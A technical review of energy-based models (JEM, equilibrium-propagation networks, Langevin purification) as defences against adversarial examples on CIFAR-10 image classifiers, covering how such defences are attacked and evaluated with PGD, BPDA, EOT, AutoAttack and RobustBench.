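# Energy-based models as a defence against adversarial examples

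## Adversarial examples, energy functions and how defences are tested

An energy-based model is a statistical model that assigns every input a number called its energy, which is low for inputs that resemble the training data and high for the rest. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Since 2019, several research groups have tried to use energy-based models as a defence against adversarial examples. They guess that an attacked image is improbable, even if it looks harmless. If so, a classifier that also estimates how probable an image is might be harder to fool, and a separate model of probable images might undo the attacker's changes before classification.

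Many defences did well in the paper that proposed them but failed when someone else designed an attack specifically for them. The methods for testing a defence therefore matter here as much as the methods for building one.

### What the attacker may change

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and ship. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The test set contains 10,000 images.

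An attack needs a limit, because an attacker who could replace the whole image would always win. Researchers usually set the limit with a norm, a measure of the size of the change δ that the attacker adds to the image x. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Its common limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, each up or down by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its common limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This lets the attacker move every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255, or a single value by half of the whole range. The changed images within the limit make up the perturbation set, also known as a norm ball.

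Researchers use the norm ball as a proxy for the changes they care about, those that leave a picture's content intact. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted the ℓ∞ ball but noted that fuller notions of perceptual similarity were an important direction for later research.

### Adversarial training

The same paper gave the most successful defence so far its standard form. Let θ stand for the classifier's weights, S for the permitted changes and L for the loss, the number that training drives down (normally the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label y a high probability). Adversarial training then means solving

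min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to an image that most increases the network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked image. If the maximum loss is small for an image, no permitted change to that image can succeed, however the attacker searches for one.

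Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many local maxima. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the perturbation set and repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ].

For each colour value, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, α sets the step size, and the projection Π moves any value beyond the limit back to the edge. For an ℓ2 limit, the attack uses the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

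Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but reached nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The team conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would not find examples with much higher loss than PGD does, and that a network trained against PGD should withstand those attacks too. The conjecture has held up well for their own defence, for which they reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the same defence and measured 47%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists it at 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks.

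In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that an adversarial training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step.

### Energy-based models

An energy-based model turns energies into probabilities by the rule

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

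E can be almost any function that takes an input and returns a number, and in practice it is a neural network with weights θ. The exponential makes every density positive, and the normalising constant Z makes the density integrate to one. If one image's energy is 1 lower than another's, its density under the model is e ≈ 2.7 times as high.

Z is hard to compute because it is an integral over every possible image, including those that look like static. Even counting only whole-number colour values, the CIFAR-10 format allows 256 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with about 7,400 digits, and a neural network's energy function has no structure that would reduce the sum to a formula. Some quantities can be computed without Z. It cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, and because it does not depend on x, it also drops out of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x.

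Training does run into it. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts θ so as to raise log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z on the training data, and Z changes with θ. Differentiating the integral shows that the derivative of log Z is minus the average of ∂E/∂θ over the model's own distribution, so that

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = ⟨∂E(x′)/∂θ⟩ − ∂E(x)/∂θ,

where the angle brackets stand for an average over images x′ drawn from the model. A step along this gradient lowers the energy of the real image x and raises the energy of the images that the model currently generates. Once the samples match the data, the two terms cancel on average and training settles.

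The average requires samples, and the usual way to get them is Langevin dynamics. In the form that Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used, the sampler starts from random noise and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (α/2) ∇ₓE(xₜ) + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution of variance α.

Each step moves the image slightly down the energy gradient and then adds random noise. The noise keeps the image from stopping at the nearest low-energy point, and over a long run the image visits regions in proportion to their probability.

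Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that the update converges to the model's distribution only as the step size goes to zero, and is biased at any finite step size. An accept-or-reject test after each step would remove the bias, but many training methods omit it and run a fixed number of steps. Practitioners also often choose the step size and the noise level separately, which Grathwohl and colleagues describe as accepting more bias in exchange for faster training. Their system continued old sampling runs instead of starting new ones at each training step, which cut the computation about tenfold but made training less stable.

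PGD and Langevin dynamics both change an image in repeated small steps, using a gradient computed through a network. PGD steps toward higher loss and stays inside a small ball around the original image, while Langevin dynamics steps toward lower energy, with added noise and without that limit. Adversarial training and energy training both then adjust the network's weights using the resulting images. Grathwohl and colleagues cited this similarity as a reason to ask whether a classifier trained as an energy-based model would be more robust than an ordinary one.

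### The energies inside a classifier

Their paper's main observation was that every ordinary classifier already contains an energy function. A classifier for K classes outputs K numbers, the logits, one for each class. Write f(x)[y] for the logit of class y. The softmax function turns logits into class probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′]), summing over all classes y′.

Now treat each logit as a negative energy, so that E(x,y) = −f(x)[y]. Then exp(f(x)[y])/Z is a probability for the image and the label together, and E(x,y) is the joint energy. Adding up over the labels gives a probability for the image alone, with the marginal energy

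E(x) = −log Σ exp(f(x)[y′]).

Dividing the joint probability by the marginal cancels Z and returns the softmax, so this interpretation doesn't change the classifier's predictions. The cross-entropy training loss, −log p(y | x), equals E(x,y) − E(x).

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits (2, 0, −1), and the first class is correct. The joint energy E(x,y) is then −2. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 8.76. The logarithm of that sum is 2.17, so the marginal energy E(x) is about −2.17. The cross-entropy is the joint energy minus the marginal energy, or −2 + 2.17 = 0.17. The softmax gives the same value, since the first class has probability 7.39/8.76 = 0.844 and −log 0.844 is 0.17.

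If the network adds 3 to all three logits for this image, the class probabilities and the cross-entropy stay the same, but the marginal energy falls to −5.17, which makes the image about 20 times as probable under the model if Z stays fixed. Ordinary training does not directly constrain the marginal energy, because the joint log-probability is log p(x) + log p(y | x) and the cross-entropy covers only log p(y | x). Making E(x) track how natural an image looks requires training for it separately, as Grathwohl and colleagues did with their joint energy-based model.

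Cross-entropy equals E(x,y) − E(x), so PGD has to widen this gap to raise the loss. It can raise the joint energy E(x,y), lower the marginal energy E(x), or do both. The identity therefore does not guarantee that an attacked image has a high marginal energy.

### How a weak attack flatters a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Any measured value is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed changes, because the test counts an image as safe when the attack fails to find a harmful change that exists. A defence can therefore raise its score by making adversarial examples harder for the attack to find, without removing any of them.

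Gradient masking occurs when a defence spoils the gradients that attacks like PGD rely on. Athalye and colleagues traced it to three causes. Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Some are randomised, so the gradient from one run points the wrong way for the next. Others pass the image through a network many times in a loop, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back. The team examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

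Two of the seven, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, used a generative model to clean images before classification, much as energy-based defences later did. PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Defense-GAN kept 55%, but the team tested it on the much easier task of recognising handwritten digits. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences without masked gradients.

The attacks used two techniques that are now standard. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with a step g that has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass, but replaces g with a simple differentiable function when computing the gradient. If g is a cleaning step whose output is similar to its input, the identity function often works. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original. Expectation over transformation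 (EOT) deals with randomness in the defence. The attacker runs the defence n times on the same image and follows the average gradient.

Both techniques are approximations and can be too weak. BPDA often needs more steps than an exact attack because each step is slightly inaccurate, and a crude stand-in for g, or too few random runs, can make a defence look more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues therefore listed warning signs: an attack that uses no gradients beats one that does, a single-step attack beats an iterative one, or an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

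One entry on RobustBench shows the first of these signs. It adds a block based on a differential equation to an existing adversarially trained network and scores 71.28% under the leaderboard's standard test. When the evaluators attacked the original network and fed the resulting images to the modified one, accuracy fell to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

That standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and maximise different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random square patches. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still labels it correctly under all four attacks.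 The settings are the same for every model, so the makers of a defence cannot tune the test in their favour, whether by accident or on purpose.

A fixed test has a matching weakness because it isn't designed for the particular defence being tested. An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence, with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they tested from leading conferences. Nearly all of these had already faced attacks described as adaptive. In most cases, the defended classifier did no better than a baseline without the defence. One of the thirteen was a generative classifier, which is closely related to the energy-based approach because it picks the class under which the image is most probable.

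Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than those in the original papers, mostly plain gradient descent on a better loss. Several of the original evaluations had maximised a quantity that could reach its peak without any misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They found the evidence for the defences inadequate, but did not say that the ideas behind them were worthless.

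The effect can be large. A defence called k-winners-take-all sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the network's output jump. RobustBench lists one such network at 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% after the evaluators restarted Square Attack thirty times. On another network with the same defence, the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

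### The yardstick

RobustBench combines the two kinds of test. It runs AutoAttack on every entry and records the lower accuracy if an adaptive attack reduces it further. To keep AutoAttack's results meaningful, its rules say a model must have gradients that are not zero everywhere, give the same answer each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop at test time.

For CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard in April 2026 was 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the model, a very large network, adversarially with 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. An ordinary undefended network gets 94.78% of clean images right and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Progress at the top has been slow. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang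 and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69%, and another team raised that to 71.07% the same year by modifying the network's architecture.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. MeanSparse adds an operation to the 73.71% network, and an attack with BPDA reduces its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

Most adversarially trained classifiers do much worse than the leader. Bunzel's averages for the 98 models on this track are 53.44% accuracy under attack and 87.49% on clean images. The clean average is about 7.6 points below that of undefended networks of the same or similar design. For ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 0.5, the average accuracy over 20 models is 76.36%, so a result at that limit can be higher than the ℓ∞ record and still be only average.

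Robust accuracy probably cannot reach 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that it would level off near 90% however much computing power and data went into training. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network had misclassified. Assuming that people would correctly label the images the network got right, average human accuracy was 90.46%. The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the attack, while staying within the 8/255 limit, had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look convincingly like another class. The human estimate is rough because all three raters came from the research team, but its agreement with the extrapolation gives some support to both. If the estimate is right, the norm ball contains a fair number of images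 whose original label no longer applies.

### Three uses of energy

Researchers have used energy functions in defences at three points, one of which is the training loss. They add a term that shapes E(x) or E(x,y) to the cross-entropy or adversarial training loss, hoping to make the classifier harder to fool. At test time the classifier works like any other, so AutoAttack applies to it directly and its score can be compared with the 73.71%.

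An energy function can also define the perturbation set by scoring how plausible each changed image is. The resulting set can replace the norm ball or keep only the part of it where the original label still applies. (Work on ambiguity sets applies a similar idea to whole probability distributions.) Robust accuracy within such a set isn't directly comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255, because a higher value may only mean that the attacker had fewer images to choose from.

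In purification, the defender runs Langevin dynamics on each incoming image for a number of steps, to bring it back towards low energy, and then classifies the result. This is the most literal use of the idea that attacked images are improbable. It doesn't change the perturbation set or the classifier, so it works with classifiers that somebody else has already trained. But it also puts random noise and a long loop between the attacker and the classifier, and Athalye and colleagues had identified both as causes of masked gradients. RobustBench's rules exclude purification for the same reasons, so estimates of its robustness depend on the attack its evaluators chose to build.

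## Classifiers trained as energy-based models, 2019–2024

Two papers from 2019 reported that training a classifier as an energy-based model makes it robust to adversarial examples. Both networks resisted attack far better than an ordinary classifier, although neither was trained on adversarial examples. Other researchers later attacked one of the networks with AutoAttack and found that its advantage was smaller but still present.

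### One energy function per class

*Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) is mainly about generating images and covers robustness in one short section. Its CIFAR-10 network takes an image and a class and returns an energy, which is low if the image looks like a member of that class. Training lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of samples produced by 60 steps of Langevin dynamics. To classify an image, the network computes its energy under each of the ten classes and picks the class with the lowest.

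This gave 49.6% accuracy on clean images, against about 95% for an ordinary network. Grathwohl and colleagues attributed the low accuracy to the normalising constants. The model learns a separate distribution of images for each class, each with its own unknown constant. Energies of −3 under "cat" and −2.5 under "dog" therefore do not show which class is more probable. When they trained their own network on the same kind of objective, it reached only 30.1%.

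Du and Mordatch attacked the model with 20 steps of PGD, treating the ten negative energies as logits. Starting from the attacked image, the defended system ran ten sampling steps under each class's energy, then chose the class with the lowest energy. The attack ignored these sampling steps. Du and Mordatch claim that this system outperforms Mądry's adversarially trained network under ℓ∞ attacks larger than 13/255.

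The attacker thus had no gradients through the sampling steps. Du and Mordatch also tried a PGD attack that included the sampling, and found it "less successful than without". This should have raised doubts about the evaluation, because an attack that accounts for the whole defence should do at least as well as one that ignores part of it. The gradients through the sampling loop were probably too noisy or unstable to follow.

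Grathwohl and colleagues repeated the test with an attack that computed gradients through the sampler and averaged them over its randomness. The perturbation size at which the energy model overtook adversarial training rose from 13 to 18 on the 0–255 colour scale. For ℓ2 attacks it was 280, or about 1.1 on a 0–1 scale.

Some of the advantage survived, but only for large perturbations, where it means little. Mądry's team had trained their network for a perturbation limit of 8, where it kept about 46% accuracy, and a model with 49.6% clean accuracy could beat that by a few points at most. At a limit of 18, the attacker can change every colour value by up to 7% of the full range. Some attacked images already lose their original content at 8, so the correct label is doubtful for more of them at 18.

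### Training a joint energy-based model

The joint energy-based model (JEM) of Grathwohl and colleagues was the first of these models to classify well. It uses the energies inside an ordinary classifier, and its training objective follows from splitting the joint probability:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

The first term is the usual cross-entropy with its sign reversed, which needs no sampling and no normalising constant. Only the second term, the marginal likelihood, needs samples from the model. Errors in the sampler therefore do not bias the part of the objective that teaches the network to classify. One training step goes as follows:

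1. Take a batch of labelled images and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Draw starting images from a replay buffer, a store of 10,000 earlier samples. With a probability of 5%, start from random noise instead.
3. Run 20 Langevin steps from each starting image, using the marginal energy E(x).
4. Compute the generative loss E(x) − E(x̂), where x is a real image and x̂ is the finished sample.
5. Add the two losses, update the weights and put the samples back in the buffer.

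JEM reached 92.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Most of the difference came from removing batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's activations using statistics of the whole batch. Removing it alone cut accuracy to 93.6%.

The method takes more computing time than adversarial training. Each Langevin step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so using 20 of them makes training take roughly twenty times as long. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes nine times as long as ordinary training.

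Training was also unstable. Occasionally the buffer supplied a sample with far higher energy than the rest, higher even than random noise. Its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than those of the other samples, and a single update could ruin the network. The team tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and skipping unusual samples, but found no version that stabilised training without hurting the results. Lowering the learning rate or taking more Langevin steps helped but slowed training. They often went back to a saved copy of the network and continued with a different random seed.

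### The first attacks on JEM

The team tested JEM in three versions. One classified the image as it came, and the others first ran 1 or 10 Langevin steps from it, in the hope of moving an attacked image back to a more probable one nearby. (Longer sampling runs later became a defence of their own, separate from the classifier.)

This time the attack covered the whole system. PGD took 40 steps from each of 20 random starts, with gradients through the Langevin steps and EOT with five sampling runs per gradient. On the one-step version, the team found that ten runs gave nearly the same result as five. Two attacks that use no gradients did worse than PGD, which suggests that the gradients were usable. Because the attacks took so much computation, the team ran them on only 300 test images. At that sample size, a measured accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of five or six percentage points.

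JEM was much more robust than an ordinary classifier to both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, even with no Langevin steps before classification, and adding steps improved it further. At many attack sizes, it was still less robust than adversarially trained networks. Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out that each of those networks was trained against the norm used to attack it, while the same JEM was tested against both norms.

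The version without Langevin steps gives the clearest evidence about energy training. It has no randomness and no loop at test time, so a standard attack can use its gradients directly.

### JEM under AutoAttack

In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) attacked the released JEM model with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, without Langevin steps. JEM kept 40.5% accuracy, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network and 70.4% for a network they had trained adversarially for the same limit. Energy training had therefore produced some robustness that a strong attack could not remove, but little more than half as much as adversarial training.

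They also tested a related claim by Grathwohl and colleagues, that JEM does not classify nonsense with high confidence. Grathwohl and colleagues had started from random noise and searched for images that JEM would classify as a car with high confidence. The resulting images had features of real cars, whereas an ordinary classifier assigned high confidence to shapeless noise.

Augustin and colleagues instead started from images outside CIFAR-10's ten classes and measured how often JEM was less confident about them than about CIFAR-10 images. Chance is 50%. JEM scored 75.0%, but this fell to 14.6% after an attacker changed the outside images within an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 to raise JEM's confidence. JEM was then usually more confident about the altered images than about the CIFAR-10 images. The adversarially trained network fell from 88.9% to 57.4%.

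*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to train joint models. It lists a robust accuracy of 40.5% for JEM, the same figure that Augustin and colleagues had published six years earlier, along with 75.73% for adversarial training and 31.93% for SADA-JEM, a 2023 successor to JEM. The paper names AutoAttack at ℓ2 0.5 as its test of robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network also comes from Augustin and colleagues' code, but it is a different model from the one with 70.4%.

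SADA-JEM is a better classifier than JEM and a much better generator, but it is about nine points less robust. Its clean accuracy is 95.5%, and its FID is 9.41 against JEM's 38.4. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better. The comparison isn't controlled, because according to Yin and colleagues, SADA-JEM uses a different optimiser to smooth the energy function and leaves augmented images (randomly cropped copies, for example) out of the generative loss. Either change could affect robustness. Still, the result is evidence against the simple account that a better density model makes a more robust classifier.

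### Why low energy near the data is not enough

That account assumes that the marginal energy restrains the classifier. For the functions themselves, it does not. Take any classifier with class probabilities p(y | x) and any energy function g(x), and define the logits as

f(x)[y] = log p(y | x) − g(x).

Subtracting the same g(x) from every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, and the marginal energy is

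E(x) = −log Σ exp(log p(y | x) − g(x)) = g(x) − log Σ p(y | x) = g(x),

because the class probabilities sum to one. Any classifier can therefore go together with any energy function. A perfect model of natural images could share its logits with a classifier whose decision boundary passes within a hair's breadth of every photograph.

In the three-class example from the previous section, the network predicts the first class at logits (2, 0, −1) and the second at (0, 2, −1), with a marginal energy of about −2.17 in both cases. The two classes tie at logits (1.43, 1.43, −1), where the marginal energy is again about −2.17. An image can therefore pass from one class to the other without becoming less probable under the model. How far its pixels must move depends on how steeply the logits change, which the marginal energy does not limit.

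The attacker may even benefit from making the image more probable, since lowering its energy E(x) is one way to raise the cross-entropy. Yin and colleagues cite an analysis which found that ordinary attacks lower E(x).

A real network computes both quantities with the same weights, so training one can still change the other, which presumably explains JEM's 40.5%. Grathwohl and colleagues noted that some ways of training energy functions resemble a penalty on steep gradients, and with gentler gradients an attacker would have to change the image more. But this is a side effect, and the training objective has no term for classifying the worst nearby image correctly.

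Training also doesn't cover the neighbourhood of each photograph very well. JEM adds random noise to the real images, with a standard deviation of 0.015 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 3,072 values, the noise has a typical length of 0.83, which is more than the attacker's limit of 0.5. But it typically moves the image by only 0.015 in any given direction, and an attacker who uses the whole 0.5 in the most harmful direction moves it about 33 times as far.

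The learned energy isn't a dependable sign of a natural image either. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, retrained the original JEM and compared its energies for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. In one run, the house numbers had the lower average energy at five of seven points during training, and the order switched back and forth. A second run improved more steadily towards the end. If the energy doesn't reliably separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, it is unlikely to distinguish a CIFAR-10 image from a copy whose pixel values have been changed slightly.

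### Equilibrium propagation

A claim from 2024 concerns networks that are energy-based in another sense. Their energy is defined over the activity of the artificial neurons, with the image held fixed, and does not measure how probable the image is. The activity changes step by step until it settles, and the settled state gives the network's answer. Connections run backwards as well as forwards, so later layers influence earlier ones as the activity settles.

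Such networks can learn by equilibrium propagation. Let Φ be the function that governs the settling, θ the weights and s the activity. In the version used here, training lets the network settle and then adds a small multiple β of the loss to Φ, once with each sign. The two nudges push the output slightly towards the correct label and slightly away from it. The network settles again each time, and the weights change in proportion to

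(1/2β) · [ ∂Φ/∂θ at one nudged state − ∂Φ/∂θ at the other ].

Each weight needs only the activity of the two layers it connects, which makes the method attractive for low-power hardware. That was the main reason for interest in it.

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, expected these networks to be robust because they settle into a state before answering. If many nearby starting points lead to the same settled state, settling should remove the effect of a small change to the image. The team left it to later work to measure how large these regions of starting points are. Researchers had already hoped for similar robustness from deep equilibrium models, which also settle before answering, but the team noted that those models are not robust without adversarial training or some other help.

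Their network had four convolutional layers. They compared it with a network of similar size trained in the ordinary way and with adversarially trained versions of that network. Because the settling steps are differentiable and involve no randomness, PGD could use exact gradients through them. They also ran AutoAttack, Square Attack and the older Carlini–Wagner attack. The table gives each network's accuracy without an attack and under AutoAttack at two ℓ∞ limits.

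| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | 3/255 | 8/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation | 88% | 63% | 15% | 64% | 27% | 6% |
| Ordinary | 88% | 20% | 5% | 67% | 15% | 7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 0.5 | 82% | 72% | 21% | 62% | 51% | 17% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 1.0 | 74% | 72% | 36% | 56% | 51% | 26% |

Mansingh and colleagues describe their network as comparable in robustness to adversarially trained ones. They base this largely on an average over all attacks and strengths, in which their network scores 58% on CIFAR-10 and the adversarially trained ones score 60% and 61%. Many of those attacks were very mild. At the usual limit of 8/255, their network's advantage over an ordinarily trained one is small on CIFAR-10 and disappears on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The adversarially trained networks had also been trained only against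 ℓ2 attacks, so they were not the strongest possible comparison for an ℓ∞ test.

The CIFAR-10 figures also have problems. The new network's four AutoAttack results, at ℓ∞ limits from 1/255 to 8/255, are identical to its four PGD results at ℓ2 limits from 0.07 to 1.00. No other network's results match in this way, so a copying error is likely, and the 63% and 15% may not be AutoAttack results. The network trained at ℓ2 1.0 scores 74% on clean images but 78% under AutoAttack at 1/255. This is impossible if the images are the same, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

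The team checked for masked gradients. They varied the number of settling steps available to PGD, and the attack grew stronger up to about 60 steps and then levelled off. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the network classified 24% of images correctly under the gradient-free Square Attack, against 6% under the full AutoAttack. Both results suggest that the gradients were usable. But PGD ran for only 20 iterations, and nobody designed an attack around the settling process, for instance one that disturbs the activity before it settles. RobustBench would not accept such a network under its ordinary rules, because the network runs a loop at test time.

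No one seems to have published a later test of these networks against attacks, so the 2024 claim rests on its authors' own measurements of a small network. Work since then has focused on size and accuracy. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (2025) reports 92.84% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) extends the method to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

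### Joint energy-based models in 2026

Researchers still train JEMs, though mostly for purposes other than defence, and the original recipe remains fragile. Knopov used 40 Langevin steps from the start, the setting Grathwohl and colleagues had used to rescue failing runs. The best checkpoint reached 92.88% accuracy, almost exactly the original figure, but all four runs, two of them with a modified sampler, collapsed between epochs 115 and 132 of a planned 150. In the two runs whose logs recorded the collapse, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24% within a single epoch. This is consistent with the 2019 explanation that a stray high-energy sample in the buffer causes the collapse, although the logs are not enough to confirm it. Knopov tested image generation and the recognition of unfamiliar images, but not adversarial attacks.

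Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, set the balance between the two losses with a coefficient α, where 0 gives a pure classifier and 1 a pure generative model. Because the gradients of the two losses can differ in size by orders of magnitude, the method rescales the generative gradient to match the classification gradient before mixing them. For ImageNet, the team trained on the compressed codes of an existing image encoder because training on pixels would have taken too much compute. On six comparisons with human vision, models between the two extremes came closest to people. One comparison covers robustness to distorted images, but not to attacks. Models that differ only in α would be well suited to showing whether more generative training brings more adversarial robustness, which the uncontrolled comparison of JEM and SADA-JEM leaves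 open.

A newer method avoids the sampling loop altogether. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) trained JEMs on 29 collections of tables, some of them with an objective called energy discrepancy. It takes a real record x, adds random noise to it, and then adds noise again in M different ways to get M altered records x′. The loss for that record is

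log [ w + (1/M) Σ exp(E(x) − E(x′)) ],

where w is a small constant that steadies the training. The loss falls when the real record has a lower energy than its altered copies. This needs no Langevin steps and no gradients with respect to the input, so it removes the main cause of JEM's cost. Like JEM's own noise, however, the altered copies are random neighbours and not the worst ones that an attacker could find. d'Hondt and colleagues mention adversarial robustness as a benefit that earlier papers had reported.

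The AutoAttack result from 2020 is still the figure used for JEM. Yin and colleagues list no robust accuracy for several of its other successors, including JEM++ from 2021. To address JEM's weakness, they added adversarial training to the classifier and replaced the Langevin sampler with PGD.

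## Energy-based models that clean inputs before classification, 2020–2022

JEM uses one network both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are, while purification uses separate networks for these tasks. The defender trains an energy-based model on unlabelled images, then uses its Langevin steps to clean each input before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Neither network depends on the other, so one energy-based model could protect several classifiers.

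### Why sampling might erase an attack

Langevin dynamics produces a chain of images, each computed from the one before. After enough steps, the probability that the chain is at any given image depends only on the energy function and not on the starting image. A run this long removes whatever the attacker added, but it also erases the content of the original photograph, so a chain that starts from a cat is as likely to end at a ship as one that starts from a ship.

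Purification therefore has to stop early. *Security Through Stochasticity* (Mitchell, 2020), a master's thesis on an early version of the defence, describes the energy function as a landscape with many basins. A chain moves around within its basin for a long time before it crosses into another, a behaviour known as metastability. If the chain's position stops depending on its exact starting point before the chain leaves the basin, some range of chain lengths will remove the attack and keep the class.

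This argument depends on the basins matching the classes, but nothing in the energy-based model's training guarantees that they do, because the model never sees a label. The argument doesn't depend on attacked images being improbable. Mitchell depicts clean and attacked images at about the same energy, because people can hardly tell them apart.

Mitchell also hoped that the chain's randomness would stop attackers from computing useful gradients through the purifier. This is gradient masking, which Athalye and colleagues had already shown to be a poor defence. A purifier can score highly because it cleans the input or because it masks gradients, and only testing it with a strong attack can distinguish the two.

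### Training a model for long chains

Long sampling chains ruin the image in most energy-based models. Training corrects the energy only at images that the sampler visits, and the sampler usually takes a few dozen steps. A longer chain can drift into low-energy regions that training never corrected, where images have oversaturated colours. One of Mitchell's models, trained with short chains that started from noise, was already losing important image features after 45 steps.

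Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, changed the training to prevent this. They never restarted their chains, whereas JEM restarts 5% of its chains from random noise at each update. Each chain therefore continued from where the previous update had left it and grew very long during training. They also trained first with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and learns quickly, and then with plain stochastic gradient descent.

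The second phase matters because the chains run while the model is still changing. If the weights change quickly, an old chain has mostly followed energy functions that differ from the current one. With a low learning rate late in training, recent versions of the model are nearly identical, so an old chain approximates a long chain run on the current model. Training can then correct the images that long chains reach.

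### The 1,500-step defence

The finished defence runs 1,500 Langevin steps on each image. Because the steps are random, two runs on the same image can lead to different predictions, so a wrong prediction could come from a successful attack or just an unlucky run. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu removed most of this ambiguity by running 150 chains from the same image, averaging the classifier's logits over the results and choosing the class with the highest average. With infinitely many chains, the prediction would be deterministic.

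They first tested it against an attacker who ran PGD on the classifier and ignored the purifier. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the attack limited to an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. It includes the two 2019 models, with their own classifiers, and shows how accuracy changes with the number of Langevin steps.

| Energy-based model | No steps: clean | Attacked | 10 steps: clean | Attacked | 1,500 steps: clean | Attacked |
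|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, Mitchell and Zhu | 95.3 | 0.0 | 95.9 | 0.0 | 84.1 | 78.9 |
| Du and Mordatch | 47.1 | 32.2 | 48.9 | 36.7 | 48.7 | 37.5 |
| JEM | 92.8 | 9.3 | 90.9 | 12.6 | 75.5 | 23.8 |

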